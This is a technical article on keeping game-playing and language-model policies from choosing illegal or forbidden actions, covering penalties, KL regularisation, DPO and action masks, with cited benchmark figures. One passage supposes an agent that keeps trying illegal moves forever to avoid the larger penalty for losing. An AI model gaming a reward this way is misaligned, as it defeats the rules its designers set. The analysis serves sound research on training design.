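Memorization alone can't easily explain why a model makes mostly legal moves in new positions. Li and colleagues tested this by choosing one of Othello's four possible first moves and removing every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, from the training data. The retrained model's error rate on the original test was 0.02%, almost as low as before. Some of the missing board positions can also arise from other first moves, so not all the boards were new. But the model receives only the sequence of moves, and the missing sequences were new.

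Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represents the board internally. They trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal values. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a model with random weights. They also changed the internal values so that the probe reported a different disc on one square, and found evidence that the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

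Karvonen did a similar experiment in chess. In each test position, he removed a piece that the model was about to move from the model's internal representation of the board, without changing the text of the game. This raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, which is strong evidence that the model computes its moves from something like a board. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining 8%.

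A learned rule of this kind is still limited by its features. It may work in ordinary positions but fail where the data contain few examples. Marosi and Antal tested this by withholding all checks from training.

### Game-trained models in 2025 and 2026

Later studies found that good results in these tests don't carry over to every task. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also tested a harder task, predicting two moves at a time. GPT-2's lowest error rate on the two-move task was 5.2% with artificial games and 28.1% with human games, far above the rates that Li and colleagues reported for a single move. To get the second move right, a model has to update the board after its own first move, so a mistake in the first can cause a mistake in the second.

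*Mixture of Masters* further trained copies of Karvonen's larger model, each on the games of a single grandmaster. The copies always played their most probable move against Stockfish and lost at once if it was illegal. They completed between 78% and 87% of games without an illegal move, depending on the grandmaster. If a model makes 60 moves in a game, this is an error rate of about 0.2% to 0.4% per move, which agrees well with Karvonen's measurements. That rate looks negligible in a test of single positions, but it ended more than one game in eight. When the program prevented illegal moves, the five strongest copies scored 11 to 15 more points per 100 games.

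Training on examples can also produce a much lower rate of legal moves. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that a language model tuned for chess made legal moves only 38.0% of the time after imitation alone. A longer procedure, which added reinforcement learning and trained the model to reason without writing out its steps, raised this to 61.0%, but the share of positions in which the model found Stockfish's preferred move stayed at 9% to 10%.

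### General language models

A general language model has no separate output for each chess move. It writes a move as text, one token at a time, and its training data cover far more than chess. Listing the legal moves in the prompt changes the logits but doesn't mask anything, so any text that isn't on the list keeps a positive probability.

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models the complete list of legal moves at every turn, and most of them still made illegal moves. In chess, GPT-4o made 0.027 illegal moves per turn, GPT-3.5-turbo made 0.371, and o1-preview made 0.000 to three decimal places. The study's table labels these values as percentages, but they make sense only as fractions, because several models with values below 1 lost most of their games by making ten illegal moves in a row within one turn, which counted as a loss.

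GPT-4o lost 5.3% of its chess games by failing ten times in a row. If each attempt had failed independently with probability 0.027, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The failures must therefore come in clusters, as they would if a model that misreads a position or the required format tends to repeat its mistake.

Seven of the 14 models in Yao and colleagues' study made more illegal moves per turn in noughts and crosses than in chess. One of them, o1-preview, averaged 0.023 in noughts and crosses and 0.000 in chess. These results do not clearly support the study's conclusion that more complex games lead to more illegal moves.

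*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps to list the legal moves in the prompt. Models were asked for a move in each of 1,000 positions, once with the list and once without, at a temperature of 0.2. The models in the first three rows below had to write out their reasoning before moving, and for the others this was optional.

| Model | Legal with the list | Legal without the list |
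|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on chess examples | 96.9% | 66.3% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning as well | 92.9% | 87.6% |

When given a list of legal moves, a model can copy one without understanding the position. Qwen3-8B seems to have relied almost entirely on copying. It learned a lot about legality from training on examples and more from reinforcement learning, although its results with the list became slightly worse.

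The models did even worse when they received only the game's moves so far and had to work out the board themselves. In that setting, without a list, o3 made legal moves 86.9% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 44.6%. Liu and colleagues also found that many replies in full games failed because they weren't in the required format, so these rates don't measure only knowledge of the rules.

In a separate test with 200 questions, Liu and colleagues asked each model to list all the legal moves of one piece. About 11% of the moves that GPT-4.1 listed were illegal, and it left out about 8% of the legal ones. For o3, both figures were 1.5%. Omissions like these could go unnoticed in a test that asks for only one move.

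### Current frontier models

A model that succeeds on 98.0% of moves, as o3 did without a list, would still have a 55% chance of at least one illegal attempt over 40 moves if the attempts were independent. The penalty for an illegal attempt depends on the competition's rules. *Mixture of Masters* ended the game at the first illegal move, while Yao and colleagues allowed nine failures in a turn. In Kaggle's Game Arena, which Liu and colleagues describe as a blitz-style competition between eight language models, a model forfeits after four failures, so a win shows only that the model found a legal move within four attempts on every turn, not how many illegal moves it tried.

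The general models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Comparable measurements for the frontier models of late 2026 are hard to find, so it's unclear how often those models still attempt illegal moves. They may well do so less often than o3, since o3 did much better than the other models of its time. But even a thousand legal moves in a row would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.3%.

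## Penalties for invalid and forbidden actions

A penalty gives a network direct evidence that an action is illegal or forbidden, whereas a record of good moves doesn't show why other moves are missing. When the policy tries such an action, the program returns a negative reward, and reinforcement learning makes the action less probable. The designer needs only a way to detect violations after the attempt, such as a rules engine. Softmax still gives every action a positive probability, so the remaining question is how small a penalty can make it.

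### How a penalty lowers a logit

Policy-gradient methods adjust the logits to raise the average reward. In a single state where action a earns reward r(a), the average is r̄ = Σ_b π(b) r(b). Under softmax, the derivative of π(b) with respect to l_a is π(a)(1 − π(a)) if b is a, and −π(a)π(b) otherwise. Adding up the terms gives

∂r̄/∂l_a = π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

In the position with the white king in check, softmax gave the rook's capture a probability of 0.57, the illegal pawn move 0.35 and the legal king move 0.09. If an illegal move earns −1 and a legal one 0, the average reward is −0.35. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the pawn move's logit is 0.35 × (−1 + 0.35) = −0.23, compared with 0.20 for the capture and 0.03 for the king move. The penalty raises the king move's logit because that move is legal, whereas training on the recorded capture lowered it along with the pawn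 move's.

Because of the factor π(a), the derivative approaches zero as the pawn move's probability does. Once that probability has fallen to 0.001, the derivative is only about −0.001. In practice, the program estimates the derivative from the actions it tries, so a policy that tries the move once in a thousand decisions receives the penalty only that often.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved how much this slows the end of training. They studied policies with a separate logit for every action in every state, trained with the exact gradient. For a single state with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall from the best possible average reward is eventually at least Δ²/(6t) after t steps, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With one legal action worth 1 and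 one illegal action worth 0, Δ is 1 and the shortfall equals the illegal action's probability. After a million steps, that probability can't be below about one in six million. A direct calculation gives roughly 1/(2t), or one in two million. Training on examples follows the same 1/t pattern. In the two-action case, making the penalty ten times as large has the same effect as making the learning rate ten times as large, which changes the constant but not the 1/t pattern.

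### The best policy under a penalty

Many programs don't maximise reward alone. They subtract a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. With a weight β, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π_ref(a))

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of which policy maximises it:

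1. Define π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solve for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z.
3. Substitute this into the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π*.

The formula is much older than its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to work on control theory from 2005 and 2007.

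The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With a penalty of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(−10), or about 0.000045. If the reference policy is the softmax policy from the chess example, the best policy gives the capture a probability of 0.87, the king move 0.13 and the illegal pawn move 0.000024. A program that reached this position 10,000 times would have about a 21% chance of trying the pawn move at least once.

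Entropy regularisation adds an entropy bonus instead, which corresponds to a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. Mei and colleagues write the optimum for one state as a softmax of the rewards divided by the weight β. The small probabilities of many illegal actions can then add up. Suppose all 4,672 of AlphaZero's outputs were available in the king-in-check position, with a reward of 0 for the three legal moves and −1 for the other 4,669 outputs. At β = 0.1, each illegal output would be only 0.000045 times as probable as a legal move, but together they would have 6.6% of the probability.

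A finite penalty can't turn a positive reference probability into zero, because exp(r/β) is positive for every finite r. A finite reward also can't make the best policy give positive probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, because any policy that did so would have infinite KL divergence from the reference. *DreOPD* (2026), a study of generative models, states in its proof the general result that, with bounded rewards, the best policy and the reference policy have the same support.

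An action that the reference policy supports can get zero probability only in a limiting case. An infinite penalty gives it zero by definition. The other case is the limit as β approaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, explains that the probability then concentrates on the actions with the highest reward among those the reference policy supports. A legal move slightly worse than the best one would also end up with zero probability, so this limit doesn't distinguish illegal moves from legal but inferior ones.

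### How large the penalty should be

With β = 0.1, raising the penalty from 1 to about 2.5 is enough to lower the pawn move's probability in the formula to one in a hundred billion, the limit needed for a billion moves. But the formula describes where training would end, and each update to the move's logit is still multiplied by the move's own probability, so the updates shrink as that probability falls. With separate logits and a learning rate of 1, reaching the limit would take roughly 20 billion steps in the two-action case.

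Mei and colleagues proved that entropy regularisation with a fixed weight speeds up convergence. The distance from the regularised optimum shrinks by at least a certain fraction at every step, instead of falling as 1/t. For a single state, however, that fraction is proportional to the smallest probability in the policy, so the guarantee is very weak when the optimum contains a tiny probability. They obtained only partial results for an entropy weight that gradually falls to zero, because their proof requires the smallest probability to stay away from zero. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the faster rate to policies whose logits are weighted sums of features, also for a fixed entropy weight.

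If the penalty is too small, breaking the rules may be the best policy. Suppose a chess program rejects illegal moves and lets the player try again, with a penalty of 0.001 per attempt and a penalty of 1 for losing the game. If each later reward counts for 0.99 times the one before, the total penalty for trying illegal moves forever is 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, so in a lost position this is better than playing on.

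A large penalty can also push a policy towards an acceptable action that isn't the best one. In an example from Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst one starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two starting values are swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to get away from it. While the worst action is still common, most of the possible gain comes from avoiding it, and the acceptable action that is already more probable benefits most.

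According to their analysis, the best action's probability can no longer fall once it is (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)) times that of the worst action, with the rewards numbered from best to worst. Here that ratio is 4. If a penalty lowered the worst reward from 0.1 to −0.9, the ratio would be 9. A heavier penalty can therefore lengthen the period in which the policy settles on an action that is allowed but not the best.

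### Valid actions that lose probability too

A penalty in one state also changes logits in other states through shared weights, as training on examples does. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an action that is invalid almost everywhere but essential in a few places. In their example, an agent has to walk right along a corridor to reach a staircase at the far end, where it needs the action "descend". On the way, "descend" never works and "right" does, so training lowers the logit of "descend". If the network's features for the staircase are similar to those for the corridor, the logit falls at the staircase too, before the agent has reached it.

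Their theorem has two conditions, which must hold until the agent first reaches the new state s*:

- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
- The features of s* have a positive product with a weighted average of the features of visited states. States where the policy often tries the invalid action, and loses a lot by it, count more.

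Let n be the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. Let A(s,a) be the advantage, meaning the expected future reward after action a minus the policy's average in that state. With features h(s) and learning rate η as before, the logit at s* falls in each step by

κ = η × average over visited s of [π(a|s) × |A(s,a)| × h(s)·h(s*)]

Write K for the sum of these decreases over T steps. In this setting, the changes to the logits of all actions add up to zero, so the average logit at s* stays where it started. Because the exponential function is convex, the denominator of softmax can't fall below its starting value. This gives the bound in the theorem:

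π(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K)/n

Taken literally, the theorem applies to few states, because a state is visited under its definition if the policy has any chance of reaching it, and a softmax policy has some chance of reaching every state the game allows. The result makes more sense for states that haven't yet appeared in the sampled experience.

Zabounidis and colleagues measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which typically five to eight are valid at a time. The "descend" action works only on a ladder and only after the player has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the average probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023, the value for random choice, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of play. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames and recovered once the agent visited staircases often enough. In another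 run, the network also learned to predict which actions were valid. The probability then fell less far, to below 0.001 within 100 million frames, and had risen above 0.1 by about 150 million.

The second environment was a task from MiniHack, a set of dungeon games. In this task, the agent walks through rooms joined by corridors. The agent's probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, the essential actions in both games kept probabilities of about 0.5 to 1.

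An invalid action in Craftax has no effect and earns a reward of zero, with no penalty subtracted. This is still worse than making progress. An explicit penalty would make the advantage more negative and, by the formula for κ, strengthen the suppression. That is the main reason a designer can't just keep raising the penalty.

Training without a mask mostly delayed learning. After a billion frames, the best-performing type of network scored 43.9 in Craftax without a mask and 45.6 with one, a difference of about 4%. The gap would have been much larger if training had ended after 100 million frames.

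### Whether the decay is exponential

Zabounidis and colleagues describe the suppression as exponential in the number of training steps, but the theorem shows only that the bound is exponential in K. K may grow slowly because κ contains π(a|s), the action's probability in the visited states. As the policy selects "descend" less often in the corridor, the pressure on "descend" at the staircase also weakens.

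A simple case shows how much this matters. Assume that there is one visited state, that its features have length 1 and that |A| is constant. Write ρ for the product of its features with those of s*. The argument about the denominator applies to the visited state too, so if the logit has fallen by D there, the action's probability is at most exp(−D)/n. Each step therefore adds at most η|A| exp(−D)/n to D. Treating the steps as continuous gives

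D ≤ ln(1 + η|A|T/n)

Since K = ρD, the bound in the theorem is at least (1/n)(1 + η|A|T/n)^(−ρ). This falls as a power of T, far more slowly than an exponential. The actual probability at s* also follows a power law here, because every logit at s* changes ρ times as much as in the visited state.

Suppose the probability has fallen from 0.023 to 0.0001 in 50 million frames. After another 50 million, it would be about 0.0000004 if the decay is exponential, or about 0.00006 if it follows a power law with ρ = 0.8. Either curve fits the reported drop, since only a starting value and a later one are reported.

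The simple case uses plain gradient descent, and Adam could bring the decay closer to exponential. So the measurements are good evidence that valid actions lose most of their probability, but weaker evidence that the decay is exponential.

The paper also gives a minimum probability under entropy regularisation, exp(−r_max/(β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. Two of the three network types used β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so even with r_max = 1 the minimum is exp(−10,000), which is far too small to protect anything. The proof also has a gap, because it relies on the entropy bonus at s*, but training computes that bonus only in states the agent visits.

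### Rewarding legality in a chess language model

*Mixture of Masters* tested penalties on the chess language models trained on individual grandmasters' games. In each position, the program sampled eight candidate moves from the model and scored them. A legal move scored 1, and text that wasn't a well-formed move scored -1. A well-formed but illegal move scored 0.5 minus its distance from the most similar legal move, measured by how many characters would have to change.

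Because of this partial credit, some illegal moves earn more than others, although the rules exclude them all equally. In the king-in-check position, the knight's move to f1 (Nf1) is legal, but its move to f3 (Nf3) isn't. The two differ in one of their three characters, so Nf3 would earn 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. This is less than a legal move would earn, but more than an illegal move whose text resembles no legal move.

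The training method, GRPO, compares each candidate only with the others from the same position, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of the eight candidates is illegal, it always ends up about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty is. If all eight are legal, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal about legality. At an illegal-move rate of 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups would contain an illegal move, so this method also loses its signal as violations become rare.

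Over 6,000 training steps, the average reward rose for all ten models, from between −0.60 and −0.28 to between 0.01 and 0.50. A model that sampled only legal moves would have scored 1, so even the best model still produced many illegal or malformed moves when sampled as in training. In games against Stockfish, where the models always played their most probable move, the typical share of games without an illegal move rose for nine of the ten.

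Their playing strength hardly changed. The table gives the five strongest models' average score per 100 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Training | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.1 | 77.1 |
| Imitation, then rewards for legality | 63.6 | 77.5 |

The differences between the rows are small compared with the variation between runs of a single model, which was typically three to six points. The mask helped far more, and masks also did better than penalties when Huang and Ontañón compared the two in a strategy game. The legality rewards made the models more cautious. All ten drew more games, and most won fewer.

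### Unlikelihood training

A program can also penalise an action that the policy hasn't tried. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced unlikelihood training to reduce repetition in generated text. This method adds the loss −ln(1 − π(a|s)) for an action a that the trainer has labelled as unwanted. The derivative of this loss is π(a|s) with respect to the logit of a, and −π(a|s) π(b|s)/(1 − π(a|s)) with respect to the logit of any other action b.

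If the trainer labels the pawn move as unwanted, the derivatives in the chess example are 0.35 for the pawn move, −0.30 for the capture and −0.04 for the king move. Gradient descent therefore lowers the pawn move's logit and raises the other two. For a rare action, this push is almost the same as the average push from a penalty of 1, but it comes at every step instead of in occasional large corrections. If a rules engine supplied the labels, the trainer could cover all illegal moves at once by using −ln of the total probability of legal moves as the loss. With either loss, the push again shrinks in proportion to the unwanted probability.

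### Preference training and displaced probability

Language models often learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under KL regularisation. Solving it for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z, and Z cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer v, the loss is

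L = −ln σ(β [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(v)/π_ref(v))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. Suppose each answer starts at 0.4, with 0.2 for everything else, and β is 0.1. If training moves the preferred answer to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.0001, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.38, although the preferred answer has lost half its probability. Everything else now has 0.8.

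*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, such as from "No" to "Nope", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as from "No" to "Yes". The study found catastrophic cases even in models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

Shared weights must be the cause in those cases. If each one-token answer had its own logit, DPO would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred answer could only become more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests a possible explanation for larger datasets. In its experiments, a single update on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one and barely affected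 unrelated answers. With many pairs, the updates from one pair interfered with related answers in others. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on its test data after DPO.

DPO can lower a rejected answer's probability much faster than an ordinary penalty can. With separate logits, the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the preferred one's eventually falls roughly as t^(−1/β), which is t⁻¹⁰ for β = 0.1. But making one rejected answer very unlikely helps little if another unwanted answer has become likely instead.

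### Forbidden actions

The environment may reward a forbidden action, so the penalty has to outweigh the gain. For example, the practice opponent must never capture a piece, but a capture might improve its expected result by 0.5. If the penalty is 1, the net reward is −0.5. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(−5), or 0.0067, about 150 times as large as for an illegal move that gains nothing. If the program detects only 80% of the captures, the average penalty is 0.8 and the factor rises to 0.05.

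Measured rates often mix forbidden and invalid actions. Zabounidis and colleagues count impossible, useless and unsafe actions as invalid, including stepping into lava, which Craftax allows. Early in training, agents without a mask chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of time steps. Random choice would do about as badly, since only 12% to 19% of the actions are usually valid. The agents' rate doesn't show how often they stepped into lava.

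A policy that rarely takes a forbidden action in one setting may take it more often in another. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove under certain assumptions that if a language model gives a behaviour any positive probability, some prompt can make it likely. The penalised optimum depends on context in a simpler way, through the reference probability. With a penalty of 1 and β = 0.1, an action with a reference probability of 1% ends up with a probability of about one in two million. If a different prompt raises the reference probability to 99%, the same penalty leaves the action at about one in 220.

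## Masks that remove actions from the distribution

When training lowers an action's probability, the gradient shrinks as the probability falls, so a softmax policy never reaches zero. A mask sets the probability to zero immediately, even in an untrained network. However, masking requires the program to identify which actions to exclude before it selects an action, whereas a penalty only requires it to detect a violation afterwards.

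In reinforcement learning with a mask, each decision has five steps:

1. The program asks the validity oracle which actions are valid in the current state.
2. It sets the logits of all other actions to minus infinity.
3. It applies softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so each excluded action has a probability of exactly zero.
4. It draws an action from the remaining probabilities.
5. It stores the mask together with the state and the action, and applies the same mask again when it computes the update.

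In the position with the white king in check, the rook's capture on e1 had a logit of 2.0, the illegal pawn move to g4 had 1.5 and the legal king move to h2 had 0.1. Taking the softmax over only the two legal moves raises the capture's probability from 0.57 to 0.87 and the king move's from 0.09 to 0.13. Both grow by the same factor, 1/0.65, where 0.65 is the legal-move mass, so the result is the policy's original distribution conditional on the move being legal. This works however small the legal-move mass is, so a masked program always plays legal moves even if its network has learned nothing about chess.

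The fifth step is easy to get wrong. Many programs use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which divides an action's new probability by its probability when it was drawn. This ratio should be 1 before the first update. If the program stores the capture's masked probability, 0.87, but later recomputes it without the mask, the ratio starts at 0.65. PPO limits the benefit of moving the ratio outside a range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Below that range, an action that turned out worse than average has no gradient, so the program would learn nothing from the capture's bad results.

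### Gradients under a mask

Huang and Ontañón show how a mask changes the update using their example of four actions with logits of 1.0, where the third action is invalid. The program makes one decision and earns a reward of 1 whichever action it takes. If it draws the first action, the gradient estimate is the reward times the derivative of that action's log-probability, which is the negative of the cross-entropy gradient.

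| | Action 1 (drawn) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with a mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the invalid action's logit has a gradient of zero. Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient, meaning that on average it points in the direction that raises the masked policy's reward fastest. The proof is short:

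1. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant.
2. Both of these operations are differentiable, with derivatives of 1 and 0.
3. Softmax is differentiable too, so the masked probabilities are differentiable functions of the network's weights.
4. The policy gradient theorem applies to any policy with differentiable probabilities, and therefore to the masked policy.

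The proof assumes that the mask depends only on the state. It doesn't cover a threshold that deletes unlikely actions, because the resulting mask also depends on the network's weights, and the probabilities jump when an action crosses the threshold. The proof doesn't require the mask to be correct. If the oracle wrongly excluded a winning move, the gradient would still be valid for a policy that never plays that move, but the program would never collect the experience that could reveal the mistake.

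Some programs draw the action with the mask but compute the gradient without it, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking. In the example, the three valid actions are equally good, so the correct gradient averages zero over the three possible draws. The naive gradient averages about 0.08 for each valid logit and −0.25 for the invalid one. It lowers the invalid action's logit only because the reward is positive, and would raise it if every action earned −1. Subtracting an average from the rewards, as many programs do, weakens this effect but doesn't remove it in every state.

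### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each resource it harvested and 1 for each it delivered to its base, in games of up to 200 steps. An action has eight parts, including the square of the unit that receives the order, the type of action and the square to attack. The agent usually has only two units to command, so a randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

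The mask covered two of the action's eight parts, the unit and the attack target, so the agent could still give its unit an impossible order, such as harvesting in a direction with no resources. The table shows the average reward per game over the last ten games, averaged over four training runs.

| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
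| Penalty of 0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No penalty and no mask | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Naive mask | 59.61 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 38.50 |
| Mask in training, none in testing | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

Masked agents found their first reward within 0.05% to 0.08% of the 500,000 training steps, or about 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 needed 1.57% of training, and those with a penalty of 1 needed 3.43%. (The paper's text gives 3.43% for the smaller penalty, but its table of results doesn't.)

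The agents with penalties had mostly learned which units they could command. On the three larger maps, they harvested almost nothing even though they selected almost no invalid units. The exception was the penalty of 1 on the largest map, where agents averaged 49.72 invalid selections per game. Four runs would produce this average if one chose an invalid unit on nearly all of its 200 steps and the other three never did. Huang and Ontañón suggest that a large penalty discourages exploration. This fits the result on the smallest map, where a penalty of 0.01 solved the task and a penalty of 1 prevented any progress.

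The experiment is good evidence that masks speed up learning when valid actions are rare. It's weaker evidence that penalties can't work, because training was short and the task was simple. In Craftax, where valid actions are more common, agents without masks scored about 4% to 12% lower than masked agents after a billion frames, depending on the type of network.

Masked agents also learned more slowly on larger maps. The share of training they needed to reach a reward of 40 roughly doubled, from 8.67% on the smallest map to 18.38% on the largest, although the number of squares grew 36-fold. Agents with naive masks needed 49.14% of training on the largest map, and their policy changed far more between updates. They scored high on the smallest map because they crossed to the other side to harvest additional resources.

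The last row of the table shows agents that trained with a mask and then played without it. On the largest map, they chose an invalid unit on about 151 of 200 steps, so about a quarter of their choices were valid, compared with the 0.35% expected from random choice. The agent's base and worker start near the same resources in every game, so a general preference for those squares probably helped. Huang and Ontañón conclude that these agents performed much better than those trained with penalties. This is true on the three larger maps, but on the smallest one the agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 did better.

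### Common mistakes

Some plausible masks don't reduce the probability of an invalid action to zero. *Maia-2*, a chess model from the University of Toronto's CSSLab, predicts human players' moves at different skill levels. A GitHub user, mcognetta, pointed out that its code multiplied the logits of legal moves by 1 and those of illegal moves by 0. An illegal move then has a logit of 0, and because the exponential of 0 is 1, the softmax still gives the move a positive probability.

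In the chess example, multiplying the logits by the mask turns 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 into 2.0, 0 and 0.1, so the illegal pawn move keeps a probability of 0.11. The error is much larger with a full list of moves. If AlphaZero's network gave each of the three legal moves a logit of 2.0 and a program masked the other 4,669 outputs this way, the legal moves together would have only 0.5% of the probability. Multiplication can even make an illegal move more likely than it was without a mask, since it would raise a logit of −8 to 0. The mistake is easy to miss because a program that always plays the most probable move would still play a legal one whenever the best legal logit is positive.

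Multiplying by the mask after softmax works if the program then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. However, the legal probabilities may all have already rounded to zero, in which case the program divides zero by zero. mcognetta recommends adding minus infinity to the illegal logits before softmax, which avoids this problem.

Label smoothing also causes trouble, because it gives masked outputs small positive targets. Suppose it takes 10% of the target and spreads it over AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs. In the king-in-check position, nearly all of that 10% goes to illegal moves. If their logits are minus infinity, the loss is infinite. If they are −100,000,000, the loss is about 10 million, too large for any real change in prediction quality to be noticeable. The program should spread the smoothing over the valid actions only.

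bubble-07 (2023), in *AlphaZero+MCTS*, reported an infinite loss in an open-source program that learns by self-play and search. The program's maintainer partly blamed label smoothing, but the published numbers suggest another cause. In three of the four training examples shown, the target gave a masked action a probability between 0.55 and 0.98. The masked logits were about −3.4 × 10³⁸, close to the limit of the 32-bit format, so those three terms alone would add up to more than the format can hold.

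The maintainer found two causes of the impossible targets. The user's modified code computed the mask before the environment carried out the action, so it listed the valid actions of the previous state. The search also assumed that rewards were never negative. The losses became reasonable after the maintainer fixed both problems, removed label smoothing and lowered the learning rate. The maintainer made these changes together, so the test doesn't show how much each one contributed.

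A third mistake is to mask illegal moves during play but not in the loss when training on examples. Timeroot (2018), in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves*, noticed this in an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The network learned how often a move is legal as well as how good it is.

Suppose that a group of states look the same to the network. Move B is legal in all of them, and move A is legal in 10%. When both are legal, A is chosen in 80% of the training examples. Without a mask in the loss, the network learns the overall frequency of A, which is 8%. During play, it gives A a probability of 8% even when both moves are legal. With a mask in the loss, the states in which only B is legal have no effect, because B already has a probability of 1 there, so the network learns the correct 80% from the rest. A network that could distinguish the two kinds of state could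 learn this without a mask in the loss.

Timeroot reported that learning became several times faster after the fix. Another user found that replacing illegal logits with −10⁸ trained about 5% faster than subtracting 1,000 from them, in a game where about half the moves were invalid. Both reports are impressions from individual projects, without controlled comparisons. The fix also has a drawback if the program will later play without a mask, because the network isn't trained to avoid illegal moves. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish learned to choose legal moves 99.5% of the time because its loss covered every output.

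Finally, a mask may exclude every action. Softmax then returns "not a number", as PyTorch's *Safe Softmax* explains, an error value that can spread through later calculations and ruin training. Using a large negative number instead of minus infinity hides the problem, because the masked logits are all equal and softmax gives every excluded action the same positive probability.

### What the network doesn't learn from a mask

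A masked action's logit has no effect on the policy. Adding 10 to the pawn move's logit in the king-in-check position would change neither the chosen move nor the reward, so the reward provides no training signal to keep that logit low. The logit can still change as training on other positions updates the shared weights.

Zabounidis and colleagues removed the mask from networks trained with one in Craftax. They found that the networks then gave the "descend" action a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. The networks' internal features hardly differed between these states and states where the action was valid. The correlation between the two sets of features stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

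Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, propose adding a loss that teaches validity. Their program decides in which order a factory's machines process jobs. The loss is the total probability of all invalid actions before masking, multiplied by a weight λ. If U is that total, the loss has these derivatives:

- λ π(a|s) (1 − U) for the logit of an invalid action
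- −λ π(a|s) U for the logit of a valid action

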